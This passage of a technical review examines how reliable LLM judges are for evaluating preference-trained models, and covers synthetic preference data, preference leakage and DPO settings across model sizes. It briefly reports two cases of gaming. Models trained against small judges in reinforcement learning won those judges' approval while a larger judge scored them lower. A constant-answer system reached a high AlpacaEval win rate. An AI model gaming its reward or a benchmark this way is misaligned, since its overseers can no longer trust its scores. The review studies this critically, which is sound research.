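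The benchmarks became popular because their first tests went well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings for $20 per evaluation. But these tests covered models of widely varying quality. University papers usually compare versions of one model that differ only in a loss function or a dataset, and these are much harder to judge.

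### Known biases

By 2024, researchers had shown that judges favour long answers, familiar formatting, answers shown in particular positions and text they wrote themselves. That year, a system that gave the same answer to every prompt reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

Better models are still biased as judges, though less so. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Their measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

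Swapping the order of the answers and correcting for length deal with two of these biases. Self-preference is harder to remove, because nobody knows how a model would judge the same answers if another model had written them. Adding a judge from another model family is a practical check.

### The same judge, run again

Yorke tested whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when a comparison is repeated. She had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0. The answers, the instructions and the judge's version stayed the same, and the temperature was zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. In three runs, the model under test, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. But between two runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed for an average of 21.2% of prompts.

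The total hardly moves because the changes nearly cancel. Between the first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. If each change counts as half a win, the net effect is 3.5 wins in 500 prompts, or 0.7 percentage points.

Even a one-point change in score can alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three runs with Arena-Hard's own method, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. Its rank varied because several other models scored within about two points of it.

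The figure of 21.2% is probably higher than usual. Yorke chose two models that were almost equally good, so many prompts were close calls. On a rerun, 43% of outcomes changed when the judge had considered the answers equal in a separate run, compared with only about 5% when it had shown a clear preference. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, so it has two chances to change.

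Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found lower rates of changed verdicts with a wider range of models. He ran four judges ten times each on the answers of ten models, also at temperature zero. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% on AlpacaEval. The likely cause is that cloud servers process many requests together, which affects how they round numbers, but Ayyagari did not test this.

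With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5, even the top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs, although the same model always came first.

Ayyagari also resampled the prompts repeatedly to test which neighbouring ranks the benchmarks can distinguish. With Gemini as the judge, Arena-Hard could not distinguish six of the nine neighbouring pairs, and AlpacaEval could not distinguish four. Removing the judge's own variation left both counts unchanged. With Haiku, whose judgments are almost always consistent, Arena-Hard still could not distinguish seven of the nine pairs. The main problem is therefore that the benchmarks have too few prompts, which running the judge more often won't fix.

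By a rough calculation, detecting a one-point gain would take about 6,400 prompts. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the difference between two models' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is $0.4/\sqrt{500}$, or 1.8 percentage points. With 6,400 prompts, it falls to half a point, so a one-point gain would be about twice the standard error.

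### Other instructions and other judges

Yorke also changed the judge's instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with other models. The last column of the table subtracts the changes that reruns alone would produce.

| Change to the judge | Change in total score (points) | Outcomes changed (%) | Beyond reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 21.2 | |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9 | 6.7 |
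| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6 | 28.2 |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 38.3 | 19.0 |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −4.0 | 35.0 | about 16 |

Gemini gave nearly the same total as GPT-4.1 but disagreed with it on more than a third of the prompts. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 disagreed with each other about half as often. Gemini and Claude each ran only once, with somewhat different settings, so the results don't isolate the effect of the judge model.

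The judge was most consistent when instructed to give only a verdict, with 5.6% of outcomes changing when it ran again. But it also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% under the usual instructions, so it may have been consistent mainly because it made fewer distinctions. Yorke had no human labels for these answers, so her study can't show which instructions produce better verdicts.

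Changing the judge can also change which model ranks higher. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which he expected one to be better, based on public rankings or the developers' own product tiers. Twelve of these orderings held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges ranked 18 to 29% of all pairs in opposite orders, though some cut-off answers may have affected the rankings. Grades are even less comparable between judges. MT-Bench grades for the same answers averaged 9.6 from Gemini and 7.6 from Sonnet 4.6.

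Judges do much better when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and asked them to judge whether a model's answer to each was right. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth for 553 of the questions and settled only the other 47 by hand.

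Judges that were about equally accurate made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, and switching judges changed this share by up to 56.1 percentage points. At the average error rate, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 questions. A shift of 56 points would turn about 12 wrong rejections into wrong acceptances, which would raise the tested model's score by about four points. A paper that copied its baseline's score from another paper with a stricter judge could report this difference as an improvement.

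Replacing a judge with a newer or larger model does not reliably improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets with human labels. Increasing the size of the Qwen3 model from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. No further increase in size, and no newer MiniMax release, produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. No judge was best on all four datasets.

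A majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's verdicts more stable but hardly more accurate, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) also found that averaging several essay grades from one model made them consistent, but on most of the tests did not make them as accurate as those of a second trained human grader.

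### New versions of a judge

When a company releases a new version of a model, researchers often assume that it will be a stricter judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on 348 research proposals, each scored by an old and a new version of the same open-weight model. They describe a judge's score for proposal $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w^\top z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's impressions of qualities such as soundness and novelty, $w$ contains the weights it gives them, $b$ is a general offset, and $g$ converts the result into a score. A new version can change any of these parts, and each change needs a different repair.

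If only $b$ changes, all scores rise or fall together. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers can correct for the shift by having both versions score the same items and fitting a conversion from the old scores to the new ones.

If $w$ changes, some items overtake others. For example, if one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 8, the second wins by 6.5 to 6 with equal weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first wins by 6.8 to 5.9. No conversion that keeps higher scores higher can restore the old ranking, so researchers have to score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

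**Lost discrimination.** If $g$ becomes nearly flat, different items get the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Converting the scores can't restore the missing differences, so the new version is unsuitable for that task. It may still work for other tasks, since the same model distinguished well between items in a code review test. Rewording the prompt also restored some of the differences between proposals.

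Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before adopting it, using about 200 calls on items of known quality. The test checks first whether the judge still distinguishes good items from bad ones, then whether it ranks them in a different order, and then whether its scoring scale has shifted. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the test needs more independent trials. When they applied the fixed thresholds to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the test diagnosed a shifted scale. A larger sample confirmed that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but the difference was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the small test.

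The simplest repair, converting the scores, works only for averages. For Qwen, a conversion fitted to at least 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap. But even one fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

Research proposals are quite different from chat answers, so these shifts may not be the same size on chat benchmarks. A judge that raised or lowered all its scores by the same amount would distort MT-Bench grades, but the effect should largely cancel out on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where the judge compares two answers. A judge that ranked answers in a different order could change the winner on any of these benchmarks, and one that was less able to tell answers apart would probably produce more ties.

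### Retired judges

A company can withdraw a model that researchers use as a judge, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the original judge for m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages, and Lushtaku and colleagues report that researchers have also used it with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT the following month, but researchers could still use it as a judge through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which did not change. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down API access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

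OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists earlier shutdown dates for other judges. On 26 March 2026, the company shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1. It scheduled GPT-4, the original judge for MT-Bench, to follow on 23 October. After January, most researchers will also be unable to repeat Yorke's main experiment with GPT-4.1, though OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated access to retired models.

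Once a judge model is retired, nobody can run it again to check a published score or add a new method to the same scale. The score does not become wrong, and differences between methods that the judge compared within one paper are as informative as before. But a researcher who judges a new method with another model and copies the baseline's score from an old paper is comparing two judges as well as two methods. In Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude lowered the score of identical answers by four points. A paper that copied a baseline score given by Claude and used GPT-4.1 to judge its own model could therefore report a four-point gain even if the two models were identical.

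Researchers can prevent this by publishing their models' answers, so that others can later use any available model to judge the old and new answers together. OpenAI has also retired the version of GPT-4 that Arena-Hard v0.1 compares other models against, but the benchmark still works because its makers saved that version's answers.

A silent change is more dangerous than an announced one, because researchers may not know they need to judge the old answers again. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, users of its automation service may still see the name of a retired GPT-4 model in their menus while the service sends their requests to GPT-4.1. A researcher who relied on such a service would report the wrong model as the judge.

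To test for unannounced changes, Yorke ran GPT-4.1 in May and August 2026 under a model name that did not specify a version. About 19% of outcomes changed, slightly less than between runs of a fixed version on a single day in October, so there was no sign that the model had changed. Regular checks need not be expensive. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, all five version changes shifted the grades, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes. One of the judges also became unavailable partway through the study.

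### Open-weight judges

Researchers can avoid retirements by using a judge whose weights they can download and keep. Lushtaku and colleagues tested this option with JudgeArena, which also records the settings of every run. They had several models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, and compared the verdicts with users' votes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

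$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Weights | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | open | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.13 | $0.44 |
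| Qwen 3.5 9B | open | 0.12 | $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | closed | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | closed | 0.11 | $0.36 |

Gemma matched the better of the two closed judges at about half the cost. But both closed judges are small, cheap models, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight judges match the best commercial ones.

All these kappas are low. If both answers win equally often and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means that the judge agrees with the user 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers labelled 200 comparisons in English and French themselves and reached a kappa of about 0.2, or 60% agreement. The judges' kappas are slightly lower than this, although the researchers write that the judges outperform it. The two sets of comparisons differ, so the safest conclusion is that the judges and the researchers were about equally bad at predicting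 a stranger's vote.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is bad. If 60% of users prefer one answer, a judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen user only 60% of the time. Users probably disagreed often here because the 20 models were strong and closely matched. The 2023 tests of MT-Bench, which found more than 80% agreement, included models as far apart as GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

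Averaging the verdicts gives more useful results. Lushtaku and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for each of the 20 models. The ratings based on Gemma's verdicts differed from those based on users' votes by 54 points on average. For two equal models, an error of that size would change the expected win rate from 50% to 58%. Ratings based on Gemma's verdicts are therefore accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank methods that differ by a few points.

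An open-weight judge also makes exact repetition possible. Yorke cites a 2024 study in which such judges, run on the researchers' own computers at temperature zero, gave identical verdicts every time. Much of this advantage disappears if researchers use the model through a hosting company, as Lushtaku and colleagues did for most of their tests. Open weights do not protect against bias or poor discrimination either, as the Mistral example shows. JudgeArena makes it easy to change the judge, its prompt and its settings, so a researcher could keep trying combinations until a favoured method wins. Choosing the settings before the experiment and publishing them would help prevent this.

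### Large gaps, small gaps and single labels

A judge's average can support a claim about a large difference, such as DPO's 16.5-point gain over SFT alone in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues. That gain is about four times the largest shift in the total that Yorke saw when changing judges, and DPO brought a similar improvement on Arena-Hard. It would be very surprising if another reasonable judge found no gain. Judges could still share a bias towards some feature that DPO encourages, so a small comparison by human raters would strengthen the claim that people prefer DPO's answers.

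The 1.5-point gap between ORPO and DPO in the same experiments may not reflect a real difference between the methods. A new judge would tend to shift both methods' scores in the same direction, so part of its effect would cancel, but different judges also rank similar models differently. Before treating such a gap as real, a reader would want results from many more prompts, several training runs and at least two judges from different model families. Few university papers on preference training include all three.

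Single verdicts are even less reliable when no correct answer exists. Researchers may use them as training labels, to flag unsafe answers, or to find prompts on which a model has become worse, but they should expect many verdicts to change on a rerun, especially the close calls. Rerunning the judge identifies the unstable verdicts, but only people or some other independent check can show whether the stable ones are right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using an LLM judge had explicitly validated it against human judgement.

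## Training data produced by closed models

Closed models judge the results of many university papers and also produce much of the training data. In the most widely used public preference datasets, language models wrote the answers and a commercial model decided which were better. Researchers can download these datasets but can't extend them in the same way once the provider withdraws the commercial model. A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own outputs, which would make the evaluation circular. Experiments so far suggest this bias can be large after SFT on a judge's answers and is much smaller after DPO on its labels.

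### From prompts to preference pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 prompts in six public collections. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT and open models with as few as 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 graded one of its own answers for about a quarter of the prompts.

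The Allen Institute for AI adapted this procedure for Tülu 3, expanding the pool to 22 models and using GPT-4o to grade the answers (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. If four answers average 4.75, 4.5, 3.5 and 2, the rejected answer may score almost as high as the chosen one or far lower. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the Tülu model itself after SFT. The final mix had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

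Others can still inspect all the prompts and search them for benchmark questions. UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the Tülu team removed them. The team also found 46.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations, and excluded it. Such overlap doesn't always explain a gain. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), DPO on UltraFeedback raised OLMo-2-7B's TruthfulQA score from 48.6 to 53.8, but DPO on the Tülu data raised it further, to 56.0.

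Some of the models that wrote the answers are no longer available, though the text of the answers remains. Even an open-weight model stays available only if someone keeps a copy and is allowed to share it. By 2024 the Tülu team could no longer get WizardLM, an open-weight model from UltraFeedback's pool, and had to replace it.

The labels are the hardest part of the data to rebuild. GPT-4's scores and written reasons are public, but outsiders can't examine the training that produced its preferences. Once GPT-4o is shut down, researchers also won't be able to use it to grade responses to new prompts for the Tülu data, and using another model would mix two grading standards.

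Whether a closed model produced the training data may not matter much for average benchmark scores. The Tülu team had five models label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, with GPT-4o at 57.3 and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at 57.2. These differences are so small that the ranking of the five labelling models means little. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or other skills with checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the five sets of labels would also produce the same style of writing.

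### Preference leakage

If GPT-4o writes the training answers and later judges the trained model, the model may have picked up GPT-4o's phrasing and layout, and GPT-4o may score these higher even when the content is no better. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, they tested for it with three "teacher" models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from pretrained versions that had not yet learned from any assistant. The teachers then judged the resulting "students" in pairs on the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

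If $W_{AB}$ is the win rate that teacher B gives to the student of teacher A, the leakage score for the two teachers is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right), \qquad \bar W_A = \frac{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}{2}$$

and $\bar W_B$ is the corresponding average for B's student. Suppose A's student beats B's student in 60% of comparisons when A judges, but in only 40% when B judges. Its average is 50%, so its own teacher's verdict is 20% above the average. The same is true of B's student, and the leakage score is 20%. These are the scores in percent, averaged over the two benchmarks:

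| Student model | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | −0.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9 | 1.7 | 21.9 |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that changing the judge moves the win rate from about 62% to 38%. This shift is far larger than the differences between DPO variants.

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both pairs with high scores include Gemini. The table would look the same if Gemini favoured its own student and the other two teachers had no bias, or if GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences. The study shows that judges can disagree strongly in favour of their own students, but three teachers are too few to show how common this is.

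The researchers ran most of their further tests only on Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair that had scored 23.6%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the two teachers, and to 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Leakage also increased with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and it did not clearly disappear below any particular share.

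The DPO result is the most relevant to research on preference training. The students first learned from human-written examples, and each teacher then only chose between two answers to each prompt. The leakage score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score for SFT. The Tülu experiment with five labellers also suggests that leakage through preference labels is low. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 20.6. This was no better than the model trained on GPT-4o's labels and slightly below the model trained on Llama 405B's labels, which scored 21.5.

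Leakage seems to occur mainly through style. The three teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They had to use Gemini 2.0 as a judge in this test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

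When a paper compares two losses, leakage should largely cancel out if both models are trained on the same pairs and scored by the same judge. It could still favour a loss that fits the labels more closely and so absorbs more of the labeller's style. Leakage is a bigger problem when a paper compares datasets, for example GPT-4's labels with human ones, and uses a GPT model as the judge.

The danger is greatest when the judge supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, because training then optimizes for whatever the judge scores highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small Qwen judges eventually got very high scores from those judges, but their scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. The drop was severe when the small judge did not reason before scoring, and milder when it did.

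### Family preference and a shared preference

Two studies from 2026 help explain these results, although neither trained any models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge answers from smaller models of the same four families. They compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better. Every family's judge gave its own family extra support, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

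The judges also predicted text from their own model family better, assigning its tokens about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. A student trained on a teacher's answers would presumably also write text that the teacher predicts well, so the same mechanism could produce preference leakage.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) found a different pattern when he re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 points more often than expected from each text's general appeal (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). But all five strongly preferred text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.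 Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, his figures come from another group's public data, so anyone can recompute them.

The two studies are compatible, since an own-model effect of up to about four points could have gone undetected in Żatuchin's data. Together they suggest that choosing a judge from a different family, the usual remedy for leakage, removes the extra support for related models but not a preference that all the models share. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), which keeps the labelling and evaluating models apart in a ranking task, notes that this can't guarantee that their pretraining data are independent. Only human ratings can show whether people have the same preference as the models.

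### Preferences from people

Some public datasets have human labels, but in most of these, language models wrote the answers and people only chose between them. The table combines figures from Cui and colleagues, *Tulu 3*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026).

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Source of the preferences |
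|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (OASST1) | 17,966 | people |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 19,578 | people |
| OpenAI summarization | 92,858 | people |
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | people |
| Arena | 155,577 | users of the Arena website |
| UltraFeedback, usual version | 61,135 | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3, mix for the 8B model | 271,409 | mostly GPT-4o |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 | model strength and LLM judges |

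Meta gathered over a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but did not release them. University groups can't easily do the same, because human labels are expensive. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. The human price is based on an earlier project with crowdworkers, and experts would cost more.

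People also often disagree with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, compared with 33% for random choices. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators for poor quality, and the remaining two agreed on 66.5% of items. Banerjee and colleagues report 80% agreement on helpfulness and 60% on summarization, but they used only 50 comparisons for each task, and two of the researchers did the labelling themselves.

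By these measures, GPT-4 predicts a person's choice about as well as another person does. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one annotator. But unlike a dataset labelled by many people, one labelled by a single model has the same errors and preferences throughout.

### Human and synthetic data compared

Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human-labelled or synthetic pairs, using SFT and then DPO. They compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets, and synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness, human-labelled data caught up only at $13,000 (10,000 pairs), where it beat the best synthetic result for only two of the three models. On summarization, it never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B's best summarization win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human-labelled data.

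Price can't fully explain the summarization result, because about 5,000 synthetic pairs, worth $100, produced most of the possible gain, and twice as many human-labelled pairs didn't match it. However, the human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a 2024 model wrote the synthetic ones. Since the chosen answers also served as the SFT data, better writing could account for the whole difference, so the result doesn't show that a model labels summaries better than people do. The evaluation also relied on an LLM judge, which could be biased towards model-written text, as other models are. The judge agreed with the two human annotators on 66% to 78% of comparisons, which is reassuring, but the samples were small.

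The Tülu team took the prompts from several preference datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and labels with their own pipeline. Models trained on the new versions did better, but because both the answers and the labels had changed, nobody can tell which change helped.

Driss and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment that kept the answers and changed only the labels. They had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the 155,577 Arena pairs, then trained reward models on mixtures of human and Gemini labels, using a small, trusted set of examples to learn how much weight each training pair should get. The weighted mixture did better than both human labels alone and an unweighted mixture. Banerjee and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data without weights and found no benefit over using the better kind alone. Model labels can therefore add useful information about human preferences,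 but pooling them with human labels without weighting may not work.

Cui and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reward models can learn human preferences from pairs labelled by another model. They trained one reward model only on GPT-4's scores and tested how well it predicted human choices in four datasets. Its average accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but nearly all of the improvement was on new examples from those same three datasets. On WebGPT, the only one of the four that neither version had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

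Results on model-labelled pairs can tell us about learning from people, but how much depends on the claim. If DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers in UltraFeedback, there is little reason to think that this happens only because GPT-4 chose them. Claims about noisy or conflicting preferences are less likely to carry over. In the synthetic data of Banerjee and colleagues, the labelling model's repeated votes matched its own majority verdict about 90% of the time, which is much more consistent than different people are with one another. A loss designed to handle disagreement might therefore help with human labels but not with these, or the reverse. Labels from one model also cannot show how a method treats people whose preferences differ from the majority's.

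### Terms of use and open alternatives

Providers also restrict what customers may do with their models' outputs. When the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 in 2024, OpenAI's terms prohibited using outputs to develop models that compete with its own, and Anthropic and Google had similar clauses. It is unclear whether an 8B model from a university competes with ChatGPT, and universities have released many datasets containing GPT-4's outputs. The uncertainty is more serious for a company that wants to use such a dataset in a product, and it may discourage developers from testing a university's recipe exactly as published. Open-weight models can also have conditions, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which allowed developers to train other models on its outputs but required the names of released models to begin with "Llama". Terms change, so a group that plans to release data should keep a copy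 of the terms that applied when it generated the data.

The Allen Institute's Dolci datasets, made for its Olmo 3 models, reduce the dependence on closed graders. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the preference data for the Instruct model start from pairs in which a stronger model wrote the chosen answer and a weaker one the rejected answer, so these pairs need no judge. This approach builds on the finding that even weak models can supply useful pairs if one model is better than the other. The developers added further pairs, some with multi-turn conversations, and tried to prevent a bias towards long answers.

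Dolci is still made largely from other models' outputs. In their slides *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) list statements such as "My name is ChatGPT / Deepseek / Qwen" among the project's data problems. They also say the final recipe combined the pairs based on model strength with pairs selected by a judge. So although researchers can inspect the data, the data are not independent of the models that produced them.

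Other groups can at least see exactly what they are training on. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports removing examples with missing or empty messages from Dolci's SFT data, which reduced the set from 2,152,112 examples to 1,944,341. Many of the removed examples were probably conversations about using tools, in which a message can contain a command but no text. If so, a model trained on the remaining data would have learned less about tools than Olmo 3 did, even though both started from the same dataset. Another researcher can check this because the data is open and the filter is documented.

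## Experiments across model sizes

Most of the findings described so far come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Anyone who applies them to a much larger model assumes that small training runs predict large ones, whether the prediction is about a setting such as the learning rate, the ranking of methods, or the shape of the training curve. Good DPO settings often fail at the next model size, and in one study of tool-using agents the ranking of algorithms changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Researchers have done better at forecasting the later part of a reinforcement learning run from its first part, but those forecasts are for the same model, not a larger one.

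### DPO settings at five sizes

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, a group led from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the Dolci preference pairs. They varied DPO's $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. The researchers used the same grid of nine settings for all five sizes and added others where a size seemed to need them. They tested every model on four chat benchmarks scored by LLM judges and on seven static benchmarks, such as GSM8K, which need no judge.

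At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so

$$\text{odds} = 10^{295/400} = 10^{0.7375} \approx 5.46, \qquad P(\text{best beats worst}) = \frac{5.46}{5.46+1} \approx 0.845$$

The best setting would therefore win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over SFT was only 176 points, equivalent to a 73% win rate. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst produced a model 119 points below the SFT model, and that model would lose about two in three comparisons with the SFT model.

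The group trained each setting once, so luck accounts for part of the range, but probably a small part. The highest and lowest of 16 results typically lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Luck alone would explain the whole 295-point range only if the standard deviation were 84 Elo points, equivalent to 12 percentage points of win rate between evenly matched models. In the studies that repeated training runs, benchmark scores mostly varied by one or two points.

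The table shows the learning rate of the best setting at each size, in millionths.

| Model size | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks | Best for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 (highest tested) | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 (highest tested) | 8 (highest tested) |
| 4B | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 2 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 4 (highest tested) | 1 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 (highest tested) | 0.4 |

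For chat, the best learning rate falls by a factor of 20 between the 0.6B and 4B models. At 8B and 14B, the best rates for chat and for static benchmarks differ by a factor of ten, so whether a setting is good depends on the test. Many of the best values lie at the edge of the tested range, and the ranges differed between sizes, so the true optima may be further apart or closer together than these results suggest.

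To measure what happens when someone reuses a setting, the researchers calculate its regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of this setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

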